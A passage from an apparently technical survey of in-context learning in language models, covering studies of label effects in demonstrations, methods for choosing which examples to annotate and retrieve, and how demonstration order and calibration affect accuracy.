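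Even the smallest models showed recognition. The smallest GPT-3, with 350 million weights, scored about ten points above chance after eight demonstrations with random labels. Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew and as demonstrations were added, while accuracy with arbitrary labels rose with both. After only 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and the largest OPT scored as well with arbitrary labels as with ordinary correct ones, but small models gained almost nothing from extra demonstrations. Accuracy with arbitrary labels rose more slowly on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most of Min and colleagues' experiments used models of up to 13 billion weights with 16 demonstrations, a range in which accuracy comes mostly from recognition.

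Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested models' prior knowledge against their ability to learn from demonstrations. They reversed every label in the demonstrations, so that good reviews were labelled "negative" and bad ones "positive", and scored the answers against the true labels. A model that relies on what it already knows keeps its accuracy, while one that follows the demonstrations perfectly scores zero. With 16 demonstrations per class, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 per cent to 22.5 per cent. Small models' accuracy hardly changed, and the original GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion weights, dropped at most to chance.

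Instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions, made models less likely to follow demonstrations with flipped labels. With all labels flipped, the accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31 per cent, but their instruction-tuned versions never fell below chance. Tuning also improved the models' use of arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points for the 8-billion-weight PaLM. Since most people now use instruction-tuned models, an example that contradicts a label's ordinary meaning may have less effect than one that gives meaning to an unfamiliar code.

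Later work on reversed labels is mixed. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse when the labels were flipped, even when scored on the flipped labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, and none adopted the reversed mapping in any of 320 conditions. However, eight reversed demonstrations often lowered the models' accuracy on sentiment tasks by more than 40 points. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) seems to conflict with these results. All of its models, including two with under 1.5 billion parameters, got better at giving flipped answers on text-understanding tasks. Some of the conflict may come from the scoring, because a model whose accuracy on flipped labels rises from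 a low start has moved towards the new mapping but may not have adopted it.

The two abilities also seem to compete during pretraining. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found this competition in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, and models in which it was stronger were worse at in-context learning.

In most of these tests, "learning a new mapping" means only attaching new names to classes the model can already tell apart, which is what the lookup circuit described earlier does. Pan and colleagues concede that this may be an advanced form of recognition. Learning a new boundary between classes is harder, and Gao and Gao's small models could not do it when the rule depended on whether a count was odd or even. Wei and colleagues found one case in which sufficiently large models could classify lists of numbers by a hidden linear rule, with only "foo" and "bar"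 as labels.

People who write labelling guidelines usually want the model to apply their definition of a category, not the everyday sense of its name. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested whether models do this by moving each definition in a set of coding guidelines to a different label, so that a model applying the guidelines would give the new label. Mistral-7B, reading news reports of protests, gave the new label 11 per cent of the time and the old one 56 per cent. On 49 categories of party policy, the figures were 3 and 30 per cent. Fine-tuning on the original annotations made the models reproduce the old labels more often, and it reliably improved their use of the definitions in only one of six cases.

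Demonstrations had more effect. Relabeling a fixed set of demonstrations redirected the model's predictions, and when the demonstrations agreed with the moved definitions, it followed the new mapping much more often. At least for models of this size, a definition that departs from the usual meaning of its label needs matching examples.

### A task no model could have memorised

The strongest recent evidence that demonstrations teach more than recognition comes from a task that uses a hidden grid of fruits. The arrangement is new in every prompt, so a model cannot have memorised the answer. The prompt includes a random walk, along with a few pairs, such as "lime" and "fig", that show which move to make. The model therefore has all the information it needs even with no demonstrations.

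Matsutani and colleagues tested three closed-weight models (Qwen3.7-Plus, Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-6.1-Terra) on the task with 0, 2, 8 or 32 demonstrations. The prompt asked for one fruit and no explanation, so the models could not reason in writing. Accuracy improved substantially with demonstrations, and GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80 per cent with 32.

When Matsutani and colleagues kept the walks in the demonstrations but replaced the answers with random fruits, the accuracy of the three Qwen3 models fell substantially. Random answers did much more harm on this task than in Min and colleagues' experiments, as one would expect, since the models did not already know the task.

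Some of what the models learned was a shortcut. On a grid of 16 fruits, the prompt's six pairs use up 12 and the query a thirteenth, and none of these can be the answer. A model that has learned this from the demonstrations can guess among the remaining three and be right a third of the time. Shuffling the random walk, which destroys the information about the grid, hardly hurt the Qwen3 models but clearly hurt the closed ones. When the closed models answered with one of the three remaining fruits, they chose the right one much more often as demonstrations increased. Matsutani and colleagues attribute a large part of the improvement, but not all of it, to elimination.

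Neither the shortcut nor the real solution fits neatly into the four-part list. The answers change from one grid to the next, so the demonstrations teach a way of reaching the answer rather than a fixed mapping. Such demonstrations also helped smaller models on ARC-AGI puzzles, where each puzzle has its own rule, and on choosing the next action on an unfamiliar website. The ARC-AGI gains were in the share of squares filled in correctly, since these models rarely solved a whole puzzle.

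### Correct demonstrations that lower accuracy

So far the question has been how much harm wrong labels do. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, turned to demonstrations whose labels are all right. They distinguish two properties. A demonstration is correct if its label is the one that the task assigns to its input. Its usefulness is the model's error rate without it minus the error rate with it:

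usefulness of demonstration i = R(D without i) − R(D),

where D is the whole set of demonstrations and R is the expected error on a given kind of query. If the error is 12 per cent without a demonstration and 10 per cent with it, its usefulness is 2 points. A negative figure means that the demonstration does harm.

Qiu and colleagues' main experiment used SST-2, a dataset of short film-review phrases that are either positive or negative. Each prompt had 32 demonstrations, and every one came with an instruction to answer only "positive" or "negative". They then replaced a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the demonstrations with versions edited to change the sentiment, and updated the labels to match. A sentence praising a film as wonderful became "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", with the label "negative". They averaged the results over 100 random draws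 for each condition and tested on unedited sentences.

As a control, they replaced the sentences with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east". If the edited sentences did harm only by making the task harder to recognise, the neutral facts should do at least as much harm.

| Accuracy on ordinary sentences (%) | No demonstrations | 32 ordinary | 16 of 32 edited | All edited | All irrelevant facts |
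|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama-2 70B | 97.3 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 87.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

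Llama-2 7B had an error rate of 3.6 per cent with no demonstrations and 43.1 per cent with 32 correct but edited ones. The usefulness of the edited set was therefore −39.5 points, compared with +3.6 for 32 ordinary demonstrations. In every model that got noticeably worse, irrelevant facts did much less damage than edited reviews, so confusion about the task cannot be the main cause of the damage. Model size made a large difference. Among the models released in 2026, the largest barely changed, but Qwen3.5 9B still lost eight points.

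The task was easy, which left little room for demonstrations to help, and in practice no one would fill a prompt entirely with negated reviews. Results on harder problems were less dramatic. For logic puzzles, Qiu and colleagues added distracting facts to eight demonstrations and shuffled their premises, leaving the reasoning and answers correct. On the hardest puzzles, Llama-3.1 8B scored 57.8 per cent with clean demonstrations, 51.9 with altered ones, and 53.0 with none. On complex arithmetic problems, adding irrelevant numbers to all 16 demonstrations lowered Llama-2 7B's score from 50.5 per cent to 28.2, but the 13B and 70B versions did not get worse. Unaltered demonstrations could also lower scores slightly. On the hardest puzzles, Gemma-4 31B scored 87.3 per cent without demonstrations and 85.9 with eight clean ones.

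Qiu and colleagues attribute the losses to a shift in evidence. Like Xie and colleagues, who describe in-context learning as inference, they treat the demonstrations as evidence about a hidden hypothesis. Here the hypothesis covers more than the task and may include which features matter, what sort of sentence to expect and how to handle distractions. Thirty-two negated reviews are all consistent with "judge the sentiment", but they also make reversing the apparent sentiment look like part of the rule, and a small model may do this even for sentences that contain no negation.

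They make this more precise with a quantity m, the share of the model's total reliance on demonstrations that goes to edited ones. If eight of 32 are edited and all count equally, m is 0.25. If the model gives those eight double weight, m is 0.4. For an edited demonstration with weight w, they derive

usefulness ≈ −[w(1 − m)/(1 − w)] · dR/dm.

The fraction is positive, so the sign depends only on how the error changes as edited demonstrations gain influence. The demonstration is harmful on ordinary queries, where the error rises with m, but it should be helpful on queries that resemble the edited sentences, because the error should fall there.

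Qiu and colleagues tested that prediction on edited queries, and it held for most models. Qwen3.5 9B scored 46.1 per cent with ordinary demonstrations and 93.9 with edited ones. Llama-2 7B scored 93.6 per cent with no demonstrations, 48.0 with ordinary ones and 88.7 with edited ones, so ordinary demonstrations roughly halved its accuracy and edited ones only restored most of the loss. Two of the smallest models did worse with edited demonstrations, even though these matched the queries. Gemma-4 2B fell from 46.1 to 28.8 per cent and Qwen3.5 2B from 39.2 to 15.8. Qiu and colleagues describe their account as an abstraction and not a full mechanism. It gives the condition under which a demonstration hurts, but as these two cases show, it cannot be used to predict whether a particular model will meet that condition.

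### What a label check leaves out

Standard tests of annotated data, such as agreement between annotators or a search for mislabelled items, check only the first of Qiu and colleagues' two properties, whether each label is right for its input. Usefulness also depends on the model, the other demonstrations in the prompt and future queries. The same 32 edited reviews lowered Llama-2 7B's performance by nearly 40 points but did not lower Llama-3.1 70B's, so a judgment about demonstrations made with one model may not hold for another.

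Some correct examples are more useful than others. When Mishra and colleagues added randomly chosen, correctly labelled examples to prompts for two models on three datasets, performance fell in all 12 comparisons. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tested five models on judging whether one text follows from another, with a single demonstration in each prompt. In 11 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, the best demonstration was one where the text did follow, though not every difference was statistically significant.

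The direct way to measure usefulness is to run the model with and without each demonstration on queries whose answers someone has already checked. For 32 demonstrations and 500 such queries, that takes 33 runs, or 16,500 answers. Even then, an accuracy of 90 per cent measured on 500 queries has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which may well be larger than the effect of any one demonstration. Qiu and colleagues defined the usefulness of a single demonstration but did not measure it, because they swapped demonstrations in groups.

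## Choosing which examples to annotate and show

A bank that wants demonstrations for its prompt has to choose which of its unlabelled messages to send to annotators and then, for each new query, which of the annotated messages to show the model. Annotation takes staff time, and the bank must choose which messages to annotate before it knows what customers will ask next. Once the messages are annotated, changing the demonstrations for each query takes only a little computation.

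The choice of demonstrations can change the results considerably. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) tried five random selections of demonstrations on SST-2, a film-review dataset. GPT-3's accuracy was 94.6, 95.0, 95.8, 93.9 and 86.9 per cent, so the worst selection scored about eight points below the average of the other four. Testing every possibility is impractical even for a small candidate pool, because there are 970,200 ways to pick three demonstrations out of 100 and put them in order.

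### Which items to annotate

Selective annotation means choosing the items before anyone labels them. Su, Kasai and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners*, proposed a method called vote-k, which aims for a small annotated set in which most future queries will have a close neighbour. A random sample tends to contain several versions of the commonest message and nothing like the rarer ones. For a budget of 100 labels, vote-k works as follows:

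1. A sentence encoder, a small model that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, turns every unlabelled item into a vector.
2. Each item votes for the 150 items closest to it.
3. The program picks the item with the highest score, recalculates the scores, and repeats until it has ten items.
4. Annotators label those ten, and the language model uses them as demonstrations to answer all the remaining items.
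5. The program sorts the remaining items by the model's confidence (the average log-probability of its answer), divides them into 100 equal groups and discards the ten most confident groups. From each of the other 90 it takes the item with the highest score.

The score discounts votes from items that already have a chosen neighbour:

score(u) = Σᵥ 10^(−c(v)).

The sum runs over the items v that voted for u, and c(v) is the number of v's 150 neighbours that the program has already chosen. A message with 100 votes from items that each have one chosen neighbour scores 10, the same as a message with 10 votes from items that have none. The votes favour typical messages, and the discount favours kinds of message not yet in the set.

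Su and colleagues tested vote-k on ten datasets, starting from 3,000 unlabelled items in each. Most runs used GPT-J, and three tasks used Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on computer code. When 18 items were annotated, every prompt contained all of them, but when 100 were annotated, each prompt contained only those most similar to the query.

| Accuracy (%) | 18 random | 18 by vote-k | 100 random | 100 by vote-k |
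|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in five grades (SST-5) | 39.8 | 47.6 | 44.2 | 53.0 |
| Topic (DBpedia) | 77.6 | 87.1 | 89.8 | 93.4 |
| Same meaning or not (MRPC) | 59.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 | 70.7 |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 36.7 | 41.0 | 37.4 | 47.3 |
| Likeliest continuation (HellaSwag) | 62.5 | 67.4 | 65.2 | 70.7 |
| Tracking a booking dialogue (MWoZ) | 33.6 | 42.8 | 47.2 | 51.4 |

Across the ten datasets, vote-k beat random annotation by an average of 5.8 points with 18 labels and 5.2 points with 100. On six of the ten, 18 items chosen by vote-k gave better results than 100 random ones. The gain was larger when the queries came from a different source than the annotated items. In classifying online comments as toxic or not, vote-k gained 5.5 points when the queries and annotated items came from the same mix of comments, and 9.9 points when the queries mentioned different demographic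 groups.

These were weak models by current standards. MNLI has three equally common labels, so GPT-J's 37.4 per cent with 100 random annotations was hardly better than guessing. The advantage also shrank as models grew. On HellaSwag, it fell from 7.5 points for GPT-Neo (2.7 billion weights) to 2.6 for GPT-3. A bank using a current model would probably gain less than the table suggests.

With a budget of 100 annotations, vote-k's advantage also depended on how Su and colleagues chose demonstrations from the annotated set. When they picked them at random for each query instead of by similarity, vote-k's set did slightly worse than a random set on HellaSwag (62.5 against 63.2 per cent), slightly better on SST-5 (41.6 against 40.6) and much worse on MWoZ (35.6 against 43.8). They attribute this to the odd items in a varied set, which similarity search shows only to queries that resemble them.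 A fine-tuning experiment supports this. A model fine-tuned on 100 HellaSwag items scored 53.5 per cent with vote-k's choice and 55.6 with a random one. After they removed the 10 per cent of items farthest from the rest, the scores were 59.6 and 56.8. But with a budget of 18, vote-k helped even though all the items were shown for every query, so outliers cannot be the full explanation.

The slowest part of vote-k is running the language model on every unlabelled item to measure its confidence. A version that uses only the votes was more than ten times as fast and lost about a point on each of three datasets.

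### Asking people about the uncertain cases

In active selection, people label the items the model is least sure of. The idea comes from active learning, a much older method for training classifiers with fewer labels. In *APE*, Qian, Sang and colleagues (2024) describe a tool for choosing prompt examples this way. Their example task is entity matching, or deciding whether two records, such as two entries for academic articles, refer to the same thing.

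APE runs the current prompt three times on each unlabelled pair of records. The runs use different temperatures (0, 0.5 and 1), a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. If R is the share of runs that answer "match", the uncertainty is the entropy

H = −R log R − (1 − R) log(1 − R).

APE shows the pairs with the highest entropy to a person, who labels them and can add an explanation. It then puts the labelled pairs in the prompt as demonstrations, scores the new prompt on separate labelled data, and starts another round.

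With three runs, the entropy is 0 if the runs agree and 0.64 if they split two to one, so APE chooses arbitrarily among the split pairs. Pairs on which the model is consistently wrong have an entropy of 0 and rank last, although a person could learn more from them than from many of the split ones. Qian and colleagues give no accuracy figures. The nearest evidence comes from Su and colleagues, who repeatedly added the items on which the model was least confident. With 100 labels, this beat random annotation by 3.2 points on HellaSwag, 2.0 on SST-5 and 2.2 on MWoZ, but it was 2.0 to 6.8 points behind vote-k. A model can also be unsure because an item is garbled or because two labels overlap, as card_arrival and card_delivery_estimate do in Banking77. In those cases, the organisers may need to clarify the guidelines before a label is useful.

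### Showing the nearest neighbours

The most common way to choose among annotated items is to retrieve the ones most similar to the query. Liu and colleagues' version, KATE, uses a sentence encoder to turn every annotated input into a vector. When a query arrives, KATE encodes it too, finds the k annotated inputs with the closest vectors, and puts them in the prompt with their answers. On 100 factual questions from Natural Questions, GPT-3 got 46 per cent right with the ten nearest questions as demonstrations and 31 per cent with the ten farthest.

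In the full test on Natural Questions, 64 random demonstrations gave 28.6 per cent and 64 retrieved ones gave 40.0. On WebQuestions the figures were 41.0 and 47.7. On TriviaQA, retrieval did worse, with 57.5 per cent for ten retrieved demonstrations and 59.2 for ten random ones. Retrieval beat random choice there only after Liu and colleagues switched to an encoder with extra training on judging how sentences relate, which raised the score to 62.4. The same extra training slightly reduced accuracy on film reviews, from 92.0 to 90.2 per cent. The encoder determines which examples count as similar, and its measure of similarity may not suit the task.

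GPT-3 did more than copy the retrieved neighbours' answers. On Natural Questions, using the nearest question's answer as the prediction scored 24.0 per cent, while GPT-3 with the neighbours in its prompt scored 40.0. One of Liu and colleagues' examples suggests what the neighbours contribute. Asked where the Dewey decimal system came from, GPT-3 answered "the library of Congress" when given random demonstrations. The retrieved demonstrations included a question about where the name Jack Russell came from, whose answer was a person, and with these GPT-3 correctly named Melvil Dewey.

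Choosing demonstrations by similar wording can also mislead the model, especially on reasoning problems. Gabouj, Charaf and colleagues (*GRAD*, 2025) give the example of a problem about sandwich prices. Retrieval returned other restaurant bills that needed different arithmetic, and the model got the answer wrong. They trained a model to write new demonstrations for each query instead of retrieving them.

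Retrieval needs a large pool of annotated examples. Natural Questions has 79,000 annotated training questions. When Liu and colleagues varied the size of the candidate pool from 1,000 to 70,000, accuracy rose with pool size for retrieval but barely changed for random selection. A prompt with 64 demonstrations may therefore depend on tens of thousands of annotated examples, even though each query uses only 64 of them.

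In *kNN Prompting*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that similarity retrieval improved only marginally as they added labelled data, and proposed a way to use the annotated items that do not fit in the prompt. They ran the model on each of these items as if it were a query and stored the probability it gave to every possible next word. For a new query, they found the three stored items with the closest probabilities and took the majority label. With 128 labelled items per class, a model with 800 million weights averaged 79.7 per cent accuracy on ten classification tasks, against 62.8 with ordinary demonstrations. For a model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 85.4 and 80.2.

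### Training a retriever on the model's own scores

A sentence encoder measures whether two texts mean similar things, but a prompt writer wants to know whether one will help the model answer the other. Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021), in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, trained a retriever on that directly. For each annotated pair of input x and output y, they used BM25, a standard search method based on shared words, to find 50 other annotated pairs with similar outputs. They then put each candidate e in a prompt by itself and had GPT-Neo compute

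s(e) = p(y | e, x),

the probability of the right answer after that one demonstration. The five candidates with the highest scores became positive examples and the five with the lowest became negative ones.

Next they trained two small encoders, one for queries and one for demonstrations, so that the inner product sim(x, e) of their vectors would be high for positive examples and low for negative ones. The training minimises

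−log [ exp(sim(x, e⁺)) / ( exp(sim(x, e⁺)) + Σ exp(sim(x, e⁻)) ) ],

where e⁺ is a positive example and the sum runs over the negatives. A new query then needs only one pass through a small encoder and a fast search, with no extra runs of the language model.

Rubin and colleagues tested the retriever on tasks that translate a sentence into a formal representation. The task in BREAK is to split complex questions into steps, and in MTOP and SMCalFlow it is to turn requests to a digital assistant into commands. For example, "call Zoey's wife" becomes a nested command that creates a call and looks up a contact by relationship.

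| Answers correct (%) | BREAK | MTOP | SMCalFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random demonstrations | 1.7 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| Sentence encoder | 21.6 | 48.7 | 43.6 |
| BM25 | 26.0 | 52.9 | 46.1 |
| Trained retriever | 31.9 | 64.2 | 54.3 |
| Best single demonstrations by s(e), using the right answer | 43.1 | 71.6 | 73.7 |

Random choice did so badly because the model had to write commands in a notation it could only learn from the prompt, and a few random demonstrations seldom include the commands a given query needs. Selection matters far more on tasks like these than in sentiment classification, where random sets already do well. The last row shows the results possible when demonstrations are chosen using the right answer, which a retriever never sees. Retrieval still falls well short of those results on SMCalFlow.

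The retriever needs annotated examples before it can be trained. BREAK and SMCalFlow each had 44,000 annotated training pairs, and scoring 50 candidates per pair would take 2.2 million runs of GPT-Neo for each dataset. A small model can do the scoring for a larger one, since the retriever trained on GPT-Neo's scores also improved results for GPT-J, GPT-3 and Codex. However, the method scores each candidate alone, so it doesn't account for whether a demonstration adds something the others lack.

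### When the neighbours all share a label

Similarity search shares that limitation, which can matter when labels are easily confused. Suppose the bank shows three demonstrations per query, and a customer writes, "I topped up an hour ago and the money still isn't in my account." The right intent is pending_top_up, also a Banking77 label. These are the five closest messages in the bank's candidate pool, with invented texts and similarities.

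| | Message | Intent | Similarity to query |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | I tried to top up and no money reached my account. | top_up_failed | 0.90 |
| B | My top-up didn't go through and the money isn't in my account. | top_up_failed | 0.88 |
| C | I tried to top up an hour ago but my bank declined it. | top_up_failed | 0.86 |
| D | My top-up says pending. When will I see the money? | pending_top_up | 0.80 |
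| E | The money I topped up was in my account and has disappeared. | top_up_reverted | 0.78 |

Nearest-neighbour retrieval picks A, B and C. All three have the same wrong intent, so a model that works like Gao and Gao's lookup circuit would find only that label to copy. As a set, A, D and E are less similar to the query, but they show the three intents it could be confused with and how those intents differ.

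A formula can express this trade-off by adding up the similarities to the query and subtracting a penalty for redundancy. One version is

value(S) = Σ sim(d, query) + λ log det W,

where the sum runs over the demonstrations d in the set S, and W is the table of similarities between them, with ones on its diagonal. The determinant, det W, is 1 if the demonstrations have nothing in common and close to 0 if some of them nearly repeat each other. For two demonstrations with similarity w it is 1 − w², which is 0.75 at w = 0.5 and 0.19 at w = 0.9. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

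Suppose A, B and C have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and every other pair has 0.5. For A, B and C, the similarities to the query add up to 2.64 and det W is 0.028, whose logarithm is −3.58. For A, D and E, the similarities add up to 2.48 and det W is 0.5, whose logarithm is −0.69. If λ = 0.1, A, B and C score 2.28, while A, D and E score 2.41, the highest of any three of the five messages. If λ is between about 0.037 and 0.079, A, B and D score highest, and if λ is lower still, A, B and C do.

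The formula does not use the labels. It works here because messages with different intents happen to be worded differently, but it could just as easily select a message that is merely off topic. Since the bank has the labels, it could also take the closest message from each of the three closest intents, which gives the same set. When the nearest neighbours all have the right intent, either method replaces two good demonstrations with two of other intents.

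A single demonstration's label can shift a model's answers. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Llama 3.1 8B judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Without demonstrations, 14 per cent of its answers would have had to change for each label to appear as often as it should. That figure fell to under 1 per cent with one demonstration labelled "entailment" and rose to 30 per cent with one labelled "neutral". For Mistral 7B, the demonstration's label made no statistically significant difference on any of three datasets. Covering every label is not always enough. Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion weights) did very badly on the three-label dataset with up to five demonstrations, even when it saw one for each label.

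### Diversity in biomedical text

Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Biomedical In-Context Learning*, used the same redundancy penalty to decide what to annotate. Their method, Dual-Div, chooses a set S from a collection V to maximise

f(S) = Σᵢ maxⱼ wᵢⱼ + λ log det W,

where i runs over the whole collection, j over the chosen set, and wᵢⱼ is the similarity between items i and j. The first term measures coverage. It is high when every item in the collection has something similar in the chosen set. A program adds one item at a time, always the one that raises f most, until it has 100. Annotators label any that need it, and a second stage picks three of the 100 to use as demonstrations by scoring them against the batch of test queries. To keep this simple, the second stage scores each candidate separately, so it does not check whether two of the three are near-duplicates.

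Dual-Div had a higher macro-F1, the main measure, than a baseline that draws 100 items at random and shows the three most similar to the test queries. The difference was 1.7 to 5.7 points across all six comparisons, which covered two models on three tasks. The tasks were finding the names of chemicals and genes, classifying interactions between drugs, and grading health advice as strong, weak or absent. Macro-F1 combines the share of a class's items that a model finds with the share of its claims for that class that are right, then averages over the classes so that rare ones count as much as common ones.

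Some of these results are less impressive than they look. Only 979 of the 5,761 drug-interaction queries contain an interaction, so always answering "none" would be right 83 per cent of the time, and no method reached that accuracy. With Qwen 2.5, the random baseline was more accurate than Dual-Div, at 78.4 per cent against 74.8 per cent. Dual-Div's macro-F1 was 0.29 with Qwen and 0.31 with Llama 3.1, compared with about 0.18 for always answering "none". On health advice, Llama with Dual-Div had a macro-F1 of 0.295, compared with about 0.289 for always answering "no advice".

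Wang, Zhan and colleagues also conclude that diversity matters more in choosing the 100 than in choosing the three. That holds for Llama, but with Qwen, adding the diversity term to the first stage alone lowered macro-F1 slightly on two of the three tasks. Before the test, they fine-tuned both models on each task for 2,000 or 4,000 steps, with two examples per step, to reduce formatting mistakes. The experiment therefore shows how selection affects a model already trained on the task, but gives little evidence about how many labels selection saves.

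### Predicting whether a set will work

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Easier to Judge than to Find*, start from the idea that it is cheaper to judge whether a given set of demonstrations will work for a query than to search for the best one. For each annotated training query, they ran the model with many random sets, each with one demonstration per label, and recorded the share of sets that led to the right answer. If this success rate is ρ, the chance that at least one of K random sets works is

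1 − (1 − ρ)^K.

If each set of demonstrations has a 20 per cent chance of working (ρ = 0.2), ten independent sets give an 89 per cent chance that at least one works, but someone still has to identify which one.

Their system, DiSP, sorts queries into four groups by how often the language model answers them correctly with different sets of demonstrations, from those it gets right with almost any set to those it gets wrong with almost every set. DiSP trains a small "router" model to predict a new query's group from its text. It also trains three "judge" models, one for each group except the hardest, to predict whether a particular set will lead to a correct answer. At test time, DiSP draws random sets one at a time and gives the language model the first one that the group's judge accepts. If the router puts a query in the hardest group, DiSP skips the judging, uses a random set and flags the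 query as risky.

The comparison covered five classification datasets. Uprise, Se² and SeDPO are retrievers trained with feedback from a language model, as in Rubin and colleagues' earlier work.

| Average accuracy (%) | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 66.4 | 69.8 |
| Random set | 73.3 | 77.8 |
| BM25 | 74.8 | 80.5 |
| Uprise | 73.6 | 80.3 |
| Se² | 72.1 | 80.1 |
| SeDPO | 71.5 | 78.4 |
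| DiSP | 77.6 | 82.9 |

With Llama, Se² and SeDPO did worse on average than randomly chosen demonstrations, and they took 115 and 157 minutes to train, compared with 7 for DiSP. On MNLI with Llama, random sets scored 66.9 per cent and beat BM25 and all three trained retrievers, which scored between 58.9 and 65.6. On SST-2, every method scored within three points of using no demonstrations.

The success rates help explain why random choice is hard to beat. Wang, Yang and colleagues ran Llama on each test query with 1,000 random sets. Averaged over the five datasets, about 69 per cent of queries were in the easiest group, where at least 96 per cent of sets worked, and about 18 per cent were in the hardest, where fewer than 8 per cent did. Better selection among random sets could make much difference only for the remaining 13 per cent. If selection had found a working set for every query outside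 the hardest group, accuracy would have averaged about 82 per cent, so DiSP achieved about half of the possible gain over random choice. Retrieved demonstrations may work for some queries on which random ones almost always fail. On the five-grade sentiment task, where 38 per cent of queries were in the hardest group, BM25 beat random choice by 5.7 points.

Nearly all the reported scores are multiples of 1/151, which suggests that each dataset had about 150 test queries. If so, a score of 75 per cent on one dataset has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and many of the differences between methods on single datasets amount to a few queries. The averages are more reliable, with a standard error of about 1.6 points.

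DiSP's risk flags were accurate but rare. It flagged 2.2 per cent of queries, and 88 per cent of those were in the hardest group. That group contained about a sixth of all queries, so DiSP missed roughly eight in nine of the hardest queries.

DiSP does not reduce the need for labels, because its judges learn from annotated queries. Prompt optimisers such as DSPy, which search for instructions and demonstrations together, also need annotated data to score their candidates. DiSP's judges are specific to a model, a prompt format and a way of drawing demonstrations. On MNLI, the hardest group included 26 per cent of queries for Llama but 10 per cent for Qwen. A team that switched models would therefore have to collect new success rates and train the judges again.

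## The order of the demonstrations

Once a bank has chosen its demonstrations, it has to put them in order. Four demonstrations have 24 possible orderings, and ten have more than 3.6 million. In theory, the order should make no difference. If each demonstration is a separate piece of evidence about the task, as in Xie and colleagues' account, the probability of all the evidence is a product of one factor per demonstration, which is the same in any order. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) proves that the ideal predictor's output does not depend on order, except when the examples drift over time or someone picks them in response to earlier ones.

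In a language model, attention draws only on earlier text, so the vectors of the third demonstration can contain information about the first two but not about the fourth. Reordering the demonstrations therefore changes their vectors, and sometimes the model's answer.

### Good and bad orderings of the same examples

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights a prompt with two film reviews, a negative one followed by a positive one. The model classified 88.5 per cent of SST-2 reviews correctly. With the positive review first, accuracy fell to 51.3 per cent, about the level of guessing. With four demonstrations, changing only their order could move accuracy from 54.3 to 93.4 per cent.

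Two months later, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orderings of four SST-2 reviews on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of 0.1 to 175 billion weights. Some orderings gave over 85 per cent accuracy and others about 50. The largest GPT-3 averaged 93.9 per cent on SST-2, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. On Subj, which involves telling subjective sentences from objective ones, it averaged 71.2 per cent with a standard deviation of 7.3. Adding demonstrations raised the accuracy of the GPT-2 models but left a large spread between orderings.

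A good ordering for one model was often a bad one for another. One ordering scored 88.7 per cent with the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 and 51.6 per cent with the 0.8-billion version. Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 orderings by accuracy for each model, and the rankings for the smallest and largest GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05. They also found no pattern of labels, such as alternating positive and negative, that worked everywhere.

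### The pull of frequent, recent and common labels

With most of the bad orderings, the model gave one label far more often than the others. Zhao and colleagues traced this to three biases. One was that GPT-3 favoured labels that appeared often in the prompt. On LAMA, a test of factual recall, half of its answers repeated one of the four answers in the demonstrations, when only a quarter should have. This bias explains why a single demonstration can be worse than none. On DBpedia, a topic dataset with 14 classes, the 2.7-billion-weight model's accuracy fell from 36.0 to 25.9 per cent with one demonstration, largely because the model kept repeating its label.

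GPT-3 also favoured labels near the end of the prompt, and this bias could outweigh its bias towards frequent labels. When three positive reviews were followed by a negative one, nearly 90 per cent of the model's answers were negative. Current small models also favour later labels. In Qwen3-4B, brake heads cancel this bias on average, but Gao and Gao found that reordering twelve demonstrations still moved the margin by more than a nat in half of the prompts.

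The third bias is toward labels that are common words in GPT-3's training text, and it does not depend on the demonstrations. Because of this bias, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist" on DBpedia, although the two classes were equally common.

### Calibration

Zhao and colleagues found that the combined effect of the three biases is usually a simple shift in the label probabilities. To measure the shift, they ran the prompt with a query that has no content, such as "N/A". They then divided the probability of each label for a real query by its probability for the empty one:

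score(y) = p(y | demonstrations, query) / p(y | demonstrations, "N/A").

The label with the highest score is the answer. In practice they averaged the denominator over three empty queries.

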